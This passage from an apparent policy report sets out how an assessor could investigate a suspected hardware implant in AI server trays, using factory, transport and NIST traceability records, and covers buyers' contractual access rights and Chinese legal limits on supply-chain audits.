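| Firmware-loading log | ODM or the distributor that programmed the chips | Unapproved firmware | Staff who control the programming station |
| Key and certificate log | ODM and the certificate issuer | Surplus or copied identities | Staff who control the issuing system |
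| Final test and parts list | ODM's integration plant | Parts changed between plants | Test engineers; altered firmware could also report false data |
| Packing record | ODM's integration plant | A swapped tray | Packing staff |

An ODM holds most of these records, and its MES administrators may be able to edit several of them, so records held by a second party are valuable. Part makers sometimes keep such records. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a talk by an Intel engineer on the company's Transparent Supply Chain initiative, which aims to give customers data on where components came from and whether they are intact. For components the initiative covers, the assessor could check an ODM's entries against Intel's data.

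Manufacturers seldom publish how long they keep production records. The hyperscaler's contract may set a period, and otherwise the ODM can largely decide. Images are probably among the first records to be deleted, because they take up the most space. But if each tray contained four boards and each board's images took up a gigabyte, the images for all 10,000 trays would fill 40 terabytes, which is very little for a cloud company. A hyperscaler that asked for copies during production would have a set that nobody at the ODM could alter afterwards.

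### Why quality control can miss a deliberate change

Factories inspect boards to find mistakes. Their engineers use a design package, which includes the parts list and the position of each part, to program both the machines that place parts and the machines that inspect them.

If an attacker adds a small chip to the design package before production, the placement machine puts the chip on every board, and the inspection program lists it as a required part, so boards with the implant pass. A board missing the chip would fail inspection, and a technician would solder one on. The electrical tests may not catch the change either, since engineers prepare them from the same design data.

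Passing results cannot expose this attack, however many there are. The assessor needs a copy of the approved design from outside the ODM's systems, such as the hyperscaler's or the chip designer's, to compare with the factory's files. To detect a change to the bare board, the board maker's copy of the artwork is also useful, because it is what the factory received.

An attacker can also leave the design alone and replace a part with another of the same size and shape. In *The Tectonic Shift in Electronic Supply Chain Assurance*, Cohen argues that optical inspection checks assembly quality and X-rays check hidden solder joints, but neither confirms that a part is authentic, approved or even the correct device. Cohen is the chief executive of Cybord, which sells software that identifies parts from their appearance, so he has an interest in stressing this weakness. He slightly overstates it,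 since many optical machines can read the text on a larger chip and catch an obvious mix-up, though not a counterfeit with copied markings.

Cohen also reports that the share of Chinese components Cybord found on electronics for AI infrastructure rose by nearly 50% from May to June 2026, after falling for five months. He doesn't give the share, and a Chinese part hasn't necessarily been tampered with. But if the mix can change that fast, an ODM's purchasing records from May don't reliably show which parts are on the boards it built in June.

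An implant added by hand to a few boards should be easier to catch, because those boards no longer match the design. Inspection could still miss it if the program checks only the places where the design has a part. An electrical test could also miss it if the implant draws little current and keeps the measurements within their permitted range.

Even when an inspection machine raises an alarm, a person may dismiss it. An Intel article on quality control at Taiwanese manufacturers describes automated visual inspection that rejects so many good units that operators have to review large numbers of them by hand. The article is about the substrates beneath chips, but the same problem on a board line would make tampering somewhat easier to hide. The assessor should therefore ask for the alarms that operators overruled, along with the images and the operators' names, because those boards passed and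 a summary of failures would leave them out.

### Between the factories and the data center

In the hypothetical order, the two main journeys are the boards' flight from Taiwan to Mexico and the finished racks' truck trip from Ciudad Juárez to Texas. At each handover, responsibility passes from one company to another, so both have a reason to record what they gave or received.

The shipper prepares a packing list showing what is in each crate. Someone at the factory may also close the truck or crate with a numbered seal and write the number on the shipping papers. The next company to handle the shipment is supposed to check that the two numbers match. A seal provides no evidence if nobody checks it, and a capable attacker can make a copy with the same number.

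Some shippers attach loggers that record location, shocks, tilt or light. Light recorded at 3 a.m. inside a crate that should be closed would suggest that someone had opened it. The readings often go straight to the logger company's servers, which gives an assessor a useful source outside the factory and carrier. However, a logger records only its own conditions, so if someone moves it to another crate, its readings won't show later tampering with the original one.

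The ODM normally hires a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, to book space with an airline. The cargo often travels under two air waybills, which are transport documents that give the number of pieces and their weight. The forwarder's waybill lists the ODM as the shipper, while the airline's may list only the forwarder and cover several customers' goods. The airline can then confirm when a consignment arrived and left, but not which boards were in it.

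Cargo may also spend days or weeks in storage. MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, offers customers warehouse space for boxes or pallets. Goods that haven't cleared customs may wait in a bonded warehouse, which operates under customs supervision. The warehouse operator has entry logs and probably video of the people who came near the pallets. But warehouses commonly record over video after weeks or months, so an assessor who first suspects that a tray was tampered with half a year after delivery will probably be too late to get the footage.

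Customs brokers prepare export and import declarations, which give quantities, weights and values but often don't list individual trays. Customs officers may open a crate for inspection, so the assessor should ask for the inspection record before treating a broken seal as suspicious. Customs papers are among the records most likely to survive, because US rules generally require importers to keep entry records for five years.

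| Transport record | Usual holder | Tampering it could reveal | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing list | ODM, freight forwarder and receiver | Missing or swapped units | ODM's packing staff |
| Seal numbers | ODM, trucking company and receiver | An opened truck or crate | Anyone who can copy a seal; staff who record a check they didn't make |
| Location and shock data | Logger company and the customer that hired it | A detour, a long stop or an opened crate | Anyone who can move the logger or edit the account |
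| Warehouse entry logs and video | Warehouse operator | Unauthorized access to the goods | Guards, system administrators |
| Air waybills and cargo scans | Freight forwarder and airline | A gap in custody, a changed weight or piece count | Forwarder's or airline's staff |
| Customs declarations and inspection records | Importer, customs broker and customs authority | A changed quantity or an unexplained opening | Whoever supplies the details; customs officials |
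| Delivery receipt and arrival photographs | Carrier and hyperscaler | Damage or a mismatch on arrival | Receiving staff |

Recorded weights may not reveal an implant, because it can weigh less than a gram, far too little to notice on a scale for racks or pallets. A change in weight is more likely to mean that someone removed, added or repacked something larger.

### One suspect tray

Suppose the assessor opens a tray in Texas and finds a component the size of a grain of rice next to the chip that stores the BMC's firmware. It isn't in the bill of materials. Someone may have added it on the production line in Tainan, at a repair bench or on the way to Texas.

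If the ODM cooperates, the assessor can use the tray's serial number to find the board's history. Say the board passed optical inspection in Tainan at 10:14, failed an electrical test at 11:02 and passed a second one at 15:40. According to the repair log, a technician replaced a faulty capacitor between the two tests.

If the 10:14 image already shows the extra component, it was added during production or earlier. The assessor should then check the placement machine's log. If the machine placed the component, it was following its program, so other boards from the same run probably have the component too, and opening a second tray would test that. If the machine didn't place it, someone probably added it by hand.

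If the 10:14 image shows an empty spot and an image taken after the repair shows the component, the assessor has reason to suspect whoever repaired the board or handled it between the two images. If the later image also shows an empty spot, the component was added after that image was taken. But the plant may not have photographed the board again after the repair. The assessor then can't tell whether the component was added during the repair or at some other time before the next image, which might have been taken when the board arrived in Ciudad Juárez or on the day the assessor opened the tray.

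A dishonest ODM could supply an image of another board, but it would risk being caught. Solder joints and part positions vary slightly from board to board, so a specialist may be able to tell whether the image matches the board in Texas.

The plants in Tainan and Ciudad Juárez belong to the same ODM and may share an MES, so agreement between their records adds little evidence. If the boards' first stop after Tainan was a forwarder's warehouse, the forwarder's records are a better check. The ODM's packing record might give one seal number and the forwarder's receipt another. Or the ODM might have logged the truck's departure at 18:00 and the forwarder its arrival at 09:00 the next day, although the drive takes four hours. Either discrepancy would be consistent with interdiction, but also with a clerk's error or a driver who stopped to sleep. The assessor would need the trucking company's location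 data to investigate further.

For tampering inside the Tainan plant, there may be no such pair of records, because the images, the repair log and the MES all belong to the ODM. A contractor that operates the test equipment and keeps its own results offers the best chance of an outside check. If its records show three electrical tests on that board and the ODM's show two, someone either worked on the board without logging it or deleted the entry. If there is no contractor and the hyperscaler never collected copies, the assessor has to rely on the ODM's own records.

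### Attacks on manufacturers' own networks

An honest ODM may still have unreliable records if someone else has been in its network. Foxconn confirmed two attacks in 2026.

In May, a ransomware group called Nitrogen said it had stolen 8 terabytes of data from Foxconn, which confirmed that a cyberattack had disrupted some of its North American factories (Check Point Research, *Threat Intelligence News*, 2026). The group said it had taken 11 million files, some of them allegedly from projects for Nvidia, Google and Dell (Ticong, *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia*, 2026). Secure Blink's *Nitrogen Ransomware Claims 8 TB Heist from Foxconn's North American Factories* adds that the claimed files included circuit board layouts, and that Foxconn had not confirmed any theft of customer data. Layouts would help someone design an implant, because they show where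 the signals run and where there is room.

On December 2, Foxconn disclosed a second attack in *Statement on Cyberattack on Certain Group Systems*, issued under its formal name, Hon Hai Precision Industry. The company said it had secured the compromised servers and that operations were normal. The attackers, who call themselves WhiteArmor, demanded $15 million (Kovacs, *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt*, 2026). They claim to have 30,120 files, including supplier information and factory access records (ThreatRoundup, *Foxconn Confirms Breach as WhiteArmor Demands $15 Million*, 2026). Foxconn has not confirmed what they took. WhiteArmor also claimed an attack on the shipping company Maersk, which confirmed a breach of systems from a business it had acquired (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

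In July, Foxconn's security chief, Wei-Bin Lee, said that the company's global footprint makes it a prime target for attackers (Lee, 2026, *AI era accelerates Foxconn's shift to global 24-hour cybersecurity coverage*).

The intruders in both attacks apparently wanted money, and nobody has reported that they changed production records. Breaking into an office server doesn't necessarily let someone edit the MES. But these attacks are public partly because extortionists publicize their attacks. A state that wanted to hide an implant would have good reason to delete one line from a repair log and stay silent. The assessor should ask the ODM whether intruders reached the MES or the image archive while it was making the trays, and how it knows. Backups from before the intrusion, or copies at another company, could show whether the records were changed.

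### NIST's plan for linking the records

NIST has proposed a way to make later changes easier to detect across a whole supply chain. The proposal is usually known by its report number, IR 8536, and the details below come from its second draft, *Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025).

They define five kinds of record, for making, assembling, shipping, receiving and employing a product (putting it into use). For the hypothetical order, the bare-board maker would write a make record for each board and a ship record for the delivery. The ODM would write a receive record when the boards arrived and an assemble record when it built the trays. The hyperscaler would then write an employ record for the data center. Each company would keep its records in a repository that its industry group governs, and an authorized customer could follow the links back through the records.

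Each link contains a hash of the earlier record. If the bare-board maker changed its make record after the ODM had linked to it, anyone following the chain could see that the hash no longer matched. Every record also includes the time of the event and the time it was entered in the repository, so a repair-bench visit in March entered in September would stand out. Ordinary factory databases don't necessarily reveal late entries, and IPC's format deliberately allows a plant to add data after production has finished.

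A hash can't show that a record was true when it was made. If the ODM's clerk enters a false date, the chain preserves it. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on the integrity of the companies that contribute to it. It also depends on each serial number staying attached to the right object. An attacker can add an implant to a tray without changing the serial number, so every link in the chain would still pass verification.

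The most useful evidence of tampering would mostly be stored outside the chain. None of the five record types is specifically for a repair or a stay in a warehouse, though the draft allows for adding more types later. Supplementary links would point to test reports, inspection results, bills of lading and customs declarations in a company's own systems, where access might be restricted or the files might disappear. Pease and colleagues let each industry group decide how long to keep records. The assessor might get a reliable assembly date for the suspect tray but find that the link to the pictures no longer works.

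The final version, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, appeared in September 2026. The scheme needs no central database and lets companies share some data while withholding trade secrets. That should make it easier for an ODM to accept, but it would also give the ODM a large say in what the assessor sees. According to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, the scheme's demonstration software was still in final review. NIST's project page, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, describes trials of it in a controlled laboratory.

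Large buyers and chip companies want something of the kind but disagree about how much to reveal. In January 2026, NIST held a workshop where Google, Microsoft and IBM gave talks and chip companies such as AMD, Intel and Micron joined a panel. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that few participants wanted to give up their internal systems for a universal one, and that participants were reluctant to expose proprietary data. They also didn't agree on who should pay. But the hyperscalers and chip companies aimed to agree within six months on a minimum set of data for automated audits, and then run a trial.

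Lightman and colleagues say NIST is starting work on a prototype for tracing chips and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. None of this will produce linked records for trays an ODM has already built. For those, the assessor has to approach each record holder separately, starting with whoever has the video.

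## Who has a contractual right to records or a visit

An assessor may know that the repair log for a suspect board is in the ODM's plant in Tainan but have no right to demand it. A contract generally binds only the companies that signed it, and the assessor's only contract is with the developer. The developer can promise access to its own files, staff and premises, and can let the assessor use rights it has against the hyperscaler, but it can't promise anything on the ODM's behalf.

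The hyperscaler may well have a right to inspect the Tainan plant. That right helps the assessor only if the hyperscaler chooses to use it and is allowed both to send an outsider and to tell the developer what the outsider found.

### The developer's contract with its cloud company

Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are rarely public. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI servers, has filed two of them with the US securities regulator, with some terms redacted.

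OpenAI signed the first, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, in May 2025. Its main text gives OpenAI no right to visit or audit the companies that made the servers. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, but it must promptly give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information. If the tested part follows OpenAI's own specifications, the results belong to both companies. OpenAI may share this confidential information with consultants who need it and accept the same restrictions. An assessor working for OpenAI could probably take part in the tests, but couldn't warn another customer of the same ODM about an implant without permission.

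OpenAI also promises not to disassemble or reverse-engineer any part of CoreWeave's systems to derive its source code or algorithms. Comparing a BMC's firmware with the official release probably doesn't breach this promise, but working out what unfamiliar code does might, unless the right to test overrides it. The trays are also CoreWeave's property, so the assessor should get written permission before opening one.

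CoreWeave may replace hardware with similar equipment without asking, as long as the agreed specifications stay the same and security and performance don't decline. An assessor who has matched serial numbers to factories may therefore find different trays in the racks a few months later.

After a security incident, CoreWeave must preserve the related records and help OpenAI investigate. But the contract defines an incident as someone losing or improperly gaining access to confidential information, or breaking into a subcontractor's facility connected with that information. An unexplained component on a board might not count until there was evidence that someone had used it. CoreWeave can also preserve only the records it has, which probably don't include a repair log in Tainan.

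The detailed security standards are in an exhibit that CoreWeave did not file, so OpenAI may have rights that outsiders can't see. If OpenAI asks for stricter standards, CoreWeave treats that as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must agree unless the request is technologically or commercially impracticable, and it charges its costs plus a margin. A developer could use a clause like this to ask for factory evidence, though the cloud company might reply that its suppliers won't cooperate.

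CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta includes no right to factory records or a factory visit in its clauses on security, confidentiality or subcontracting. It is more favorable to assessors in listing auditors among the people who may see confidential information. It also requires CoreWeave's subcontractors to accept CoreWeave's obligations, but this applies to companies that help provide the service, which probably excludes a company that only sold CoreWeave a rack.

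### What buyers can demand from manufacturers

The hyperscaler's contract with the ODM matters more, but such contracts are harder to find. Large companies publish standard purchase terms, but these may not apply to their most important suppliers. Google (2024), for example, states that any separate written agreement with the supplier overrides its public terms.

A clause in Dell's *Purchase Order Terms and Conditions* comes close to what an assessor would want. Dell "or its designee", which could be an outside security tester, may inspect a product during production, wherever the work is done, and the supplier must make its own vendors help. The clause sets no notice period and doesn't limit the inspection to quality or labor, but it covers only the product, not the factory's records. Dell uses these terms for small purchases for its own use, from suppliers it expects to pay less than $500,000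 a year, so they don't show what Dell can demand from the factories that build its servers.

Apple's purchase terms for New Zealand allow it to audit a seller's operations, records, systems and facilities on 24 hours' notice, to check the bills and whether the seller and its subcontractors have complied with the order. If an order included security requirements, an audit could cover them. The right belongs to Apple, so an assessor would need Apple's cooperation.

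Oracle's published physical security standards for goods in storage and transit, dated October 2024, bind its suppliers and their subcontractors. Drivers may not make unscheduled stops, and nobody may open a sealed package unless Oracle or customs officials direct it. Suppliers must report signs of tampering immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. They must keep seal records and security video for at least 30 days, which may be long enough to investigate a theft but is often too short to investigate tampering.

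Supplier codes of conduct often have purposes other than detecting tampering. The labor section of Google's code, for example, bans forced labor and requires suppliers to let workers quit without penalty if they give reasonable notice. An auditor checking compliance with those rules would read employment contracts and interview workers, and would have little reason to ask for a firmware log.

Manufacturers have standard terms of their own. Flex's *Manufacturing Services Agreement* (2022) is a template from a large contract manufacturer whose work overlaps with that of the ODMs. It gives the customer no right to enter the factory or audit its records. The customer can inspect the goods after delivery and accepts them by default unless it rejects them within ten business days. The template does provide for on-site security audits, but these are of suppliers and carriers that the customer has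 chosen. Flex picks the auditor and the customer pays.

A customer can't get around this by printing an inspection clause on its order form, because Flex's template overrides any order form. Dell claims the same priority for its own terms over a supplier's paperwork. An inspector's access to a factory may therefore depend on which company's form the two sides signed. A hyperscaler placing a very large order would negotiate its own terms, so Flex's template is better evidence of a manufacturer's opening position than of the final deal.

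Some buyers contract directly with parts makers. Cisco's *Master Purchase Agreement* (2003) with the chip maker Integrated Device Technology has attachments on failure analysis and notice of product changes. Cisco also had a *Master Purchase Agreement* (2011) with GSI Technology, another component maker. A hyperscaler that chooses its own memory or accelerator supplier may have a similar contract and could then ask that supplier for records without going through the ODM.

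For the hypothetical order of 10,000 trays, the chain of rights looks like this:

| Contract | Who can make demands | What comparable public terms provide | What the assessor can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor and developer | Assessor | Whatever the two agree | The developer's own files, staff and premises |
| Developer and hyperscaler | Developer | Security testing and information about security standards | Tests in Texas, if the developer passes on its rights |
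| Hyperscaler and ODM | Hyperscaler | No entry (Flex); inspection or audit by the buyer (Dell, Apple) | Nothing |
| ODM and board maker | ODM | Help with the original buyer's inspection, if the ODM has to require it (Dell) | Nothing |
| Board maker and materials supplier | Board maker | None found | Nothing |

A search of public terms found no clause that entitles an assessor hired by an AI developer to enter a server factory or see its records. The search covered CoreWeave's two contracts, Flex's template, Cisco's two agreements, and purchase terms or supplier standards from Dell, Apple, Google and Oracle. It found no contract between a hyperscaler and a Taiwanese ODM, so such a right may exist in an unpublished contract.

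Government buyers can write broader rights into their contracts. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) Standard* (2024), which a private assessor can't invoke, suppliers agree to cooperate with audits and inspections, and main contractors must make their subcontractors apply certain controls.

### Where flow-down clauses fail

In principle, flow-down clauses could extend a duty to keep repair logs or admit inspectors down the supply chain, from the hyperscaler's contract with the ODM to the laminate supplier. But the hyperscaler has no contract with the board maker, so if the board maker turns an inspector away, the hyperscaler can usually complain only to the ODM. If the ODM's contract with the board maker simply copies the words "the buyer may inspect", the buyer in that contract is the ODM, and the hyperscaler's inspector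 has no right to enter. The clause has to name the hyperscaler and its agents at every level.

Suppliers can also refuse requirements that a customer passes on. Flex's template has a procedure for customers that sell to governments and need to pass on official rules. The customer has to give Flex at least 90 days' notice, and Flex may refuse the rules or accept them in return for higher fees and longer delivery times. If Flex doesn't answer within the 90 days, it is treated as having accepted them. The procedure doesn't cover requirements from a private AI developer, so the customer would have to negotiate those as an ordinary change to the contract.

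A supplier that is the only source of a part has even less reason to agree to an inspection clause. If only one company makes the specified connector, the ODM has to accept its terms or redesign the tray. A memory maker with a long queue of customers can likewise refuse one. Thiergart and colleagues recommend having several sources for critical components, but acknowledge that the market may not offer them. In that case they call for other protections, which for an assessor would probably mean more testing of the delivered parts.

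Contractual rights to records and visits don't extend past a broker. Flex's template allows a list of approved vendors to include brokers, resellers and distributors. If the ODM buys 2,000 flash chips from a broker, it can make the broker promise to keep records and allow visits. But the broker can't impose new duties on the company that sold it the chips a year earlier, and may not know who had them before that.

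The duty can also fall on the wrong company in a corporate group. The ODM that signs the contract might be a Taiwanese parent, while a separate Mexican subsidiary owns the plant in Ciudad Juárez. Oracle deals with this by requiring suppliers to make their affiliated companies comply. Flex's template allows it to pass work to an affiliate without asking the customer, so a right to visit one named factory could become worthless halfway through an order.

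An ODM that is willing to give an assessor access may still have promised confidentiality to another customer. The same production line can make boards for two rival hyperscalers on the same day. Under terms like those in Flex's template, the ODM may share one customer's confidential information only with people who need it for that customer's work, which excludes an assessor sent by the other customer.

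This problem is manageable for inspection images and test results, which have serial numbers, so the ODM can extract those for the 10,000 trays and leave out the rest. Video of a repair bench or a log of who used the MES is harder to separate, because one technician may have worked on both customers' boards within an hour. If the ODM removes the rival's entries itself, it can also remove anything it wants to hide. An independent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with both customers could check the full log and give the assessor only the relevant parts, but both customers would have to agree.

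### Who has leverage

Nvidia's recent export checks show how much a dominant supplier can require. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia cut the list by more than half after steps that included sending staff to data centers, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) describes a further tightening in July, after investigations into smuggling by people linked to Supermicro, a US server maker. In December, Nvidia was examining whether some shipments involving Taiwan complied with US rules, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026).

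These checks concern diversion, the secret resale of restricted chips to buyers in China. The inspectors check whether a customer is a real business and still has its servers, so a tray with an implant would pass if it was in the right building. The reported visits were also to customers' data centers, whereas an assessor looking for tampering needs to visit the factories. Still, companies apparently let Nvidia's staff in and disclosed their contracts and end users because they risked losing their supply of chips, and a developer renting 10,000 trays can't make a comparable threat.

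Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington, and there is no sign of similar pressure over tampering. It has also used its power selectively. According to a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner after prosecutors had indicted three people linked to the company, including a co-founder. Inspections also don't always work. The US government had earlier pushed Nvidia to have Dell and Supermicro spot-check their customers, and five people involved in smuggling said they had evaded Supermicro's inspections (TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*).

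Nvidia could probably require ODMs to keep inspection images and admit outside assessors as a condition of receiving accelerators. None of the reports on the 2026 checks mentions such a requirement. An AI developer that wants these terms may do better to persuade Nvidia than to write to each factory.

The hyperscaler has the most direct leverage over the ODM, and its leverage is strongest before it awards an order. ODMs compete for these contracts, and losing one large customer would hurt them. Once production starts, the hyperscaler needs the trays on time and can't easily move the work elsewhere. Shortages weaken its position further, because an ODM with full factories can take a less demanding customer.

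Developers differ in what they can get from their cloud companies. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to provide a requested feature unless doing so is impracticable, while Meta's lets CoreWeave choose whether to provide it. The largest developers could probably get a cloud company to promise factory evidence when they sign a new contract. A small developer renting a few hundred trays on standard terms almost certainly could not.

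### Terms for the next order

For trays already in Texas, the assessor can only ask the hyperscaler to use whatever rights it has. For the next order, the developer can ask the hyperscaler to write access into its contract with the ODM. Manufacturers don't publish prices for most of the terms below. Judging by the 90 days in Flex's template, a developer should probably start at least three months before the hyperscaler places the order, and expect a higher price or later delivery.

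The simplest change is to name the assessor as the hyperscaler's agent for inspections, much as Dell's terms allow for a designee. The clause should cover records as well as goods, list the plants, and allow the assessor to make copies. It should also let the assessor report directly to the developer, because otherwise the hyperscaler would see the findings first and could withhold embarrassing ones. ODMs have reasonable objections to outsiders, who may also work for competitors or see other customers' products. Agreeing on two or three acceptable firms in advance would meet some of these objections and prevent the ODM from rejecting every candidate after a problem arises.

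A month's notice of a visit would give someone at the plant time to alter a repair log, but an assessor who arrives unannounced may find that the relevant engineer is away and the line is building a rival's servers. Apple's 24-hour notice period is a usable precedent.

A more valuable term would require the ODM to send images, test results, repair entries and firmware hashes every day, as it builds the trays, to a storage company that neither side controls. The assessor could open these records after an agreed event, such as the discovery of an unlisted component. The ODM couldn't alter them in the meantime, and the assessor might not need to visit. Storage would cost little, but the ODM may object that the records reveal its defect rates and repair times, which the hyperscaler could use to negotiate a lower price. Encrypting the records, and requiring both the ODM and an independent party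 to unlock them, would protect those figures, but the contract must then specify what happens if the ODM refuses.

The hyperscaler could also have sample boards set aside from each production run, so that the assessor has a reference unit, presumed clean, to compare with a suspect tray. Keeping four boards from each of ten runs, for example, would provide 40. The boards don't need accelerators, which keeps the cost down. Someone from outside the plant should choose them at random and seal them, because an insider who knew which boards were samples could avoid tampering with them. The samples wouldn't reveal a change to the design itself. An ODM might object to an outsider holding its boards for years, because a competitor could learn from them.

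A resident inspector would work in the plant throughout production to watch the repair bench, observe firmware being loaded, and seal crates. This is the only term here that puts an outsider in the room while someone could be tampering, but it is probably also the most expensive. Watching one workstation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and the hypothetical order passes through two of the ODM's plants. Manufacturers would worry about an outsider learning their methods and seeing rivals' products every day. A part-time inspector who chose shifts at random would cost less and might still deter an insider.

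Notice of changes should be the easiest term to obtain. Cisco's 2003 agreement had an attachment on product changes, and Dell's terms forbid a supplier to substitute materials without written consent. For AI servers, the ODM should have to report any new factory, production line, parts maker or broker, along with the affected serial numbers. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST guidance under which a new factory location or a new seller is a reason to inspect the hardware. An ODM short of parts may object that waiting for consent would stop production. The hyperscaler could allow urgent changes without prior consent if the ODM reports them within a day or two and keeps samples of the old and new parts.

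All of these terms need a penalty large enough to matter to the ODM. Under Flex's template, the customer's remedy for a defective product is a repair, a replacement or a refund, and a missing repair log might not count as a defect. The hyperscaler could instead make the records part of the delivery, so that it doesn't have to accept or pay for a tray until the tray's records have arrived.

Better terms with the ODM won't necessarily give access to its suppliers' factories. The hyperscaler may have to contract directly with the makers of the most sensitive parts, as Cisco did with its chip suppliers. For the connectors and power converters from China, even an agreed inspection clause may conflict with Chinese limits on audits.

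## Collecting evidence from factories in China

If one of the Chinese power converters in the hypothetical order looks suspicious, the factory that made it may be willing to share its records to keep the ODM as a customer. But Chinese law limits what information people may gather about a supply chain, what they may send abroad and who may receive it, so the factory's consent may not be enough.

### Decree No. 834 and its two readings

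Premier Li Qiang signed Decree No. 834 of the State Council, China's cabinet, on March 31, 2026. The government published it on April 7, and it took effect immediately. According to *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, the decree's 18 articles are meant to prevent supply-chain risks. They also let the government take countermeasures against foreigners who undermine Chinese supply chains.

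Article 13 matters most to an assessor. It lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese laws, regulations or departmental rules by investigating supply chains in China or collecting information about them, according to the translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. The Justice Ministry's explanation also mentions breaches of "relevant state provisions". White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* points out that Article 13 doesn't specify these provisions or define an "investigation".

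Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. The US law firm Steptoe reads Article 13 as a reference to existing laws, which would mean that audits that were legal before the decree are still legal. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* agrees that there is no new prohibition, but warns that the undefined wording might cover factory audit requests and questionnaires about raw materials. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) advises companies to assume that any structured collection of data about a Chinese company's supply chain could attract scrutiny, particularly if they send the data abroad. Zhong Lun summarizes Article 13 as a "ban on unauthorized audits", although its own translation does not require audits to be authorized.

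The narrow reading fits the text better, since Article 13 applies only when someone breaks another rule. But a factory manager has to answer a request without knowing how officials will interpret the article, so refusing is safer. Steptoe expects some Chinese suppliers to become less willing to cooperate.

The size and purpose of a request also affect the risk. According to Sidley's *China's New Supply Chain Security Regulations*, a proportionate check tied to one transaction should generally be defensible. Facility audits, estimates of production capacity and detailed supply-chain maps need more care, especially if a foreign regulation prompts them. An assessor should therefore ask what happened to one lot of converters, without asking how many the factory can make or who could replace it.

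No penalty under Article 13 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The rules for supply-chain investigations that the Commerce Ministry issued in June don't settle what an outsider may ask a factory. They cover the ministry's own investigations of foreign governments and companies, as Akin Gump's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) explains.

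### Espionage, secrets and data exports

For an individual, the most serious risk is the Counter-Espionage Law. Since an amended version took effect on July 1, 2023, espionage has included stealing, prying into, buying or unlawfully providing documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they aren't state secrets. The law doesn't define that phrase and can apply to foreigners with no connection to a spy agency. Security officers may examine a suspect's electronic devices and stop them from leaving the country. An assessor who visits China should therefore carry a laptop that holds no findings about other clients.

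State secrets can include economic and scientific information as well as military plans. A connector factory that also supplies the armed forces may hold such secrets, and its manager may be unable to explain why one production line is off limits. The revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are sensitive but not classified.

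Acquiring a database in China can be dangerous even when it is offered for sale. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells that he had helped a US company buy. His defenders said the authorities had classified the data only after the sale.

The Data Security Law of 2021 governs exports of data. A company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, which roughly means data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Rules issued in March 2024 eased this requirement. A company doesn't have to submit data for assessment as important unless an authority has told the company that the data is important or has published a description that covers it. Data from international trade and cross-border manufacturing is also exempt if it contains no important data or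 personal information.

X-ray images of one lot of converters would normally qualify for this exemption. However, Steptoe's *Auditing the Auditors* warns that, since Decree No. 834 linked supply-chain information to the data-export rules, officials are more likely to examine transfers that once seemed routine. Letting an assessor in Texas view files on a Chinese server also counts as an export, so a video call doesn't avoid these rules.

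Factory logs often name the worker at each station, which makes them personal information. Sending the names abroad requires a legal ground and may require each worker's separate consent. The factory can replace the names with numbers and keep the list that matches them. The assessor could still see, for example, that operator 41 repaired all three suspect converters, but would need the factory to identify that worker.

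### A customer's request and a government's request

Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The rule has no exception for harmless data, so it could even cover a quality certificate. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business license.

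China's 2018 law on international criminal judicial assistance has a similar rule for criminal cases. Without approval, foreigners may not gather evidence in China for a foreign criminal case, and people and companies in China may not supply it. Governments are supposed to request evidence from each other through official channels.

Neither rule normally prevents the converter factory from sending images that the ODM requests under its purchase contract, because a customer is not a law enforcement body. The limits on secrets and exports still apply.

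The legal status of a request for factory evidence can depend on who appointed the assessor. An assessor hired by the developer is making a commercial request, but one appointed by a US regulator might be collecting data for a foreign enforcement body, even when asking for the same images. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include administrative regulators as well as the police.

Passing the records on later is harder to classify. Suppose the factory sends images to the ODM, the ODM sends them to the developer, and six months later the developer gives them to the FBI. The factory supplied only its customer, and the developer's copy is in Texas. But if the factory knew from the start that the FBI wanted the images, Chinese officials could regard the customer as a go-between. The assessor should tell the factory beforehand whether a government may see the records, although the factory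 may then refuse.

Decree No. 835, a companion to No. 834, lets the Chinese government counter what it considers improper use of foreign law against Chinese interests. Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026), in *China new rules on supply chain security*, report that the authorities have already enforced the new rules in response to a European Commission investigation into subsidies. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835 Countering Unlawful Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Measures in Practice*, one question in judging a foreign measure is whether the conduct has a sufficient connection with the country that imposed the measure. A US regulator could argue that a converter installed in Texas has such a connection. Chinese organizations can ask for permission to comply with certain foreign measures, but Sidley describes this procedure as untested.

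### How investigators and auditors have fared

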